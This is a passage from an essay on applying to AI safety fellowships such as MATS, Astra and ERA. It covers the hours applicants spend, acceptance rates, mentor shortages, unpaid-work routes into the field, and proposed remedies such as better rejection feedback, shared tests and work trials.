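| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |

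The total is about 60 hours, because MATS and Astra shared a two-hour coding test that appears in both rows. yeedrag believed ERA had made offers to about 1% of its applicants, yet its process took yeedrag less than a sixth as long as MATS's. ERA screened people with a form and a five-minute recorded answer before anyone did a long interview. So a program can be very selective without asking much of most applicants, though nobody has shown whether ERA's method finds equally good fellows.

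In applying to MATS, yeedrag spent four hours on the general form and thirteen on questions from individual streams. If each of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 spent only four hours, together they spent about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. MATS made offers to 126 of them.

An applicant with a 5% chance each time would need 14 attempts to have an even chance of getting in, which would take nearly five years at MATS's current rate of three fellowships a year. Real chances vary widely among applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviewing with twelve mentors, receiving five offers and turning them all down. Reapplying seems to help at MATS, where streams favored returning applicants.

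Long applications are hardest on people with jobs. A MATS fellow who had moved from South Africa for the program after several rejections elsewhere complained that fellowships often set their deadlines for the same weekend and don't tell applicants in advance how many stages to expect. This favors people with a lot of free time, who aren't necessarily the best researchers. Job applications can be even longer. One senior professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Seven of the paper's 18 job-seekers had at some point felt that they couldn't keep going.

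### The case for a high bar

Programs reject able people partly because each experienced researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well. When MATS still accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd acknowledged that many of those it rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers". But his figures suggest that a lack of willing mentors doesn't fully explain the shortage of supervision. Applications from mentors have been growing 2.2-fold a year, while applications from fellows have been growing 1.8-fold. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. It either judges most mentor applicants unsuitable or can't afford them.

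Żurek's own research found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Those programs aren't rejecting applicants for lack of places, so they must believe that the remaining applicants fall below the standard. How accurately they assess applicants therefore matters a great deal.

A high bar also protects the field's aims. When MATS began advertising more widely in 2023, its organizers said they would keep selecting for concern about AI risk because fellows without it might use their training to make AI more capable, and would take places from people who cared. A commenter on Kidd's post gave an example from recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020, saying the workshops' clearest effect on any participant was that the person quit an unrelated job a few months later to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI.

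This danger grows as the MATS name becomes more valuable. The fellow who attended two MATS cohorts suggested the website should say plainly that AI could kill everyone. This might put off people who want MATS on their CV to help them get into a PhD program or a well-paid job at an AI company. This alumnus evidently thinks the name works as a credential for both.

The fellowships also accept people whom universities would not consider for research posts, since only about 15% of MATS fellows have a PhD. Even yeedrag's 22 hours at MATS are far less than the years a doctoral student spends before learning whether anyone will hire them.

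Defenders also point to other ways in. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a LessWrong post, is by someone who began a full-time career change in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly on applications. It advises readers to choose the risk that worries them most, find out who is working to prevent it, and offer them specific help for free. This advice depends on organizations being more willing to hire a volunteer they have seen at work than a stranger. Similarly, one commenter had handed over an organization that maintains AI safety resources to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping out competently. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background to Transition* is by a former school principal in Abu Dhabi who moved into a full-time AI safety job within about a year.

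The post recommends this only to people with a financial safety net. Commenters stressed the point, and one advised having at least six months' more savings than you expect to need. People with children or student loans could do only a few hours a week. Another commenter thought the approach was a poor fit for policy work, because lobbying is hard without the right network and credentials, and an amateur can do harm. The writer replied that the help could be very modest, such as pointing out mistakes on an organization's website.

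The designer did more or less what *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends. She built something useful on her own, and an organization thought it good enough to show to investors but offered her only more unpaid work. She eventually got into a responsible AI design program and won an award that pays for her next project, both outside the effective altruism community. So unpaid work can attract attention without leading to a job, and as with the fellowships, nobody has counted how often it leads to one.

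### Proposed remedies

An applicant who collected rejection letters from about 20 organizations found that nearly all the letters advised people to apply again. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which most applicants to advanced fellowships already know. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends that every program write at least two letters, one for people who narrowly missed out and one for those who need much more training. ML4Good already has seven versions. MATS gave one late-stage applicant long comments on their work test, largely written by a language model. Better feedback would weaken the gatekeeping a little, because people who narrowly missed out would know to reapply and others could stop wasting their time, but it wouldn't make the credential any more formal. One commenter pointed out that feedback adds work for people already busy with a recruitment round,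 and that in some countries specific feedback carries a legal risk because it could suggest unlawful discrimination.

The MATS fellow from South Africa proposed that when a program rejects promising applicants, it should write to other programs on their behalf, describing their strengths and weaknesses and the reason for the rejection, and ask those programs to fast-track them. Żurek similarly suggests letting people who narrowly miss out go straight to the interview stage elsewhere. This would help people like those on MATS's waiting list, but a letter showing that MATS nearly accepted someone would become a new credential, and applicants without one might look worse than they do now.

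MATS and Astra already accept the same coding score and references, which saves applicants time. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* recommended going further and copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government program in which graduates in any subject took one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them.

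A shared test would reduce the advantage of knowing the right people, but it would also be the most formal credential, and one bad result would count everywhere. yeedrag's experience is a reason for programs to keep deciding separately. MATS turned yeedrag down, while Astra made an offer based on the same coding score and references. If Astra had adopted MATS's decision, it would have rejected someone it wanted.

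MATS Research proposes that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would turn a private reference into something like a university transcript. It would most help fellows with little-known mentors and employers who don't know the mentors. But it would do nothing for rejected applicants, and would probably widen the gap between them and fellows. Its value would also depend on mentors judging those qualities separately, and the four scores they already give MATS mostly reflect one general impression.

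*Stop Applying And Get To Work* proposes that the first application form take less than 15 minutes and not ask for a CV, and that organizations say how many people usually apply and how they choose between them. The aim is to save applicants' time, but without CVs, reviewers also couldn't choose by the name of a university or fellowship. That would weaken both gatekeeping and the value of credentials, at least until the next stage. The difficulty is finding a question that takes a few minutes to answer, reveals something about ability, and is hard to answer well with a chatbot.

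The four-week work trials that some employers suggested to MATS Research would do more than any other remedy to replace the credential with direct observation, and they would give more people a chance to show what they can do. They would disadvantage people who can't leave a job or family for a month, or who need a visa to attend in person. A team would still have to decide who gets a trial, and when hundreds of people apply, it would probably start with those who had already done a fellowship.
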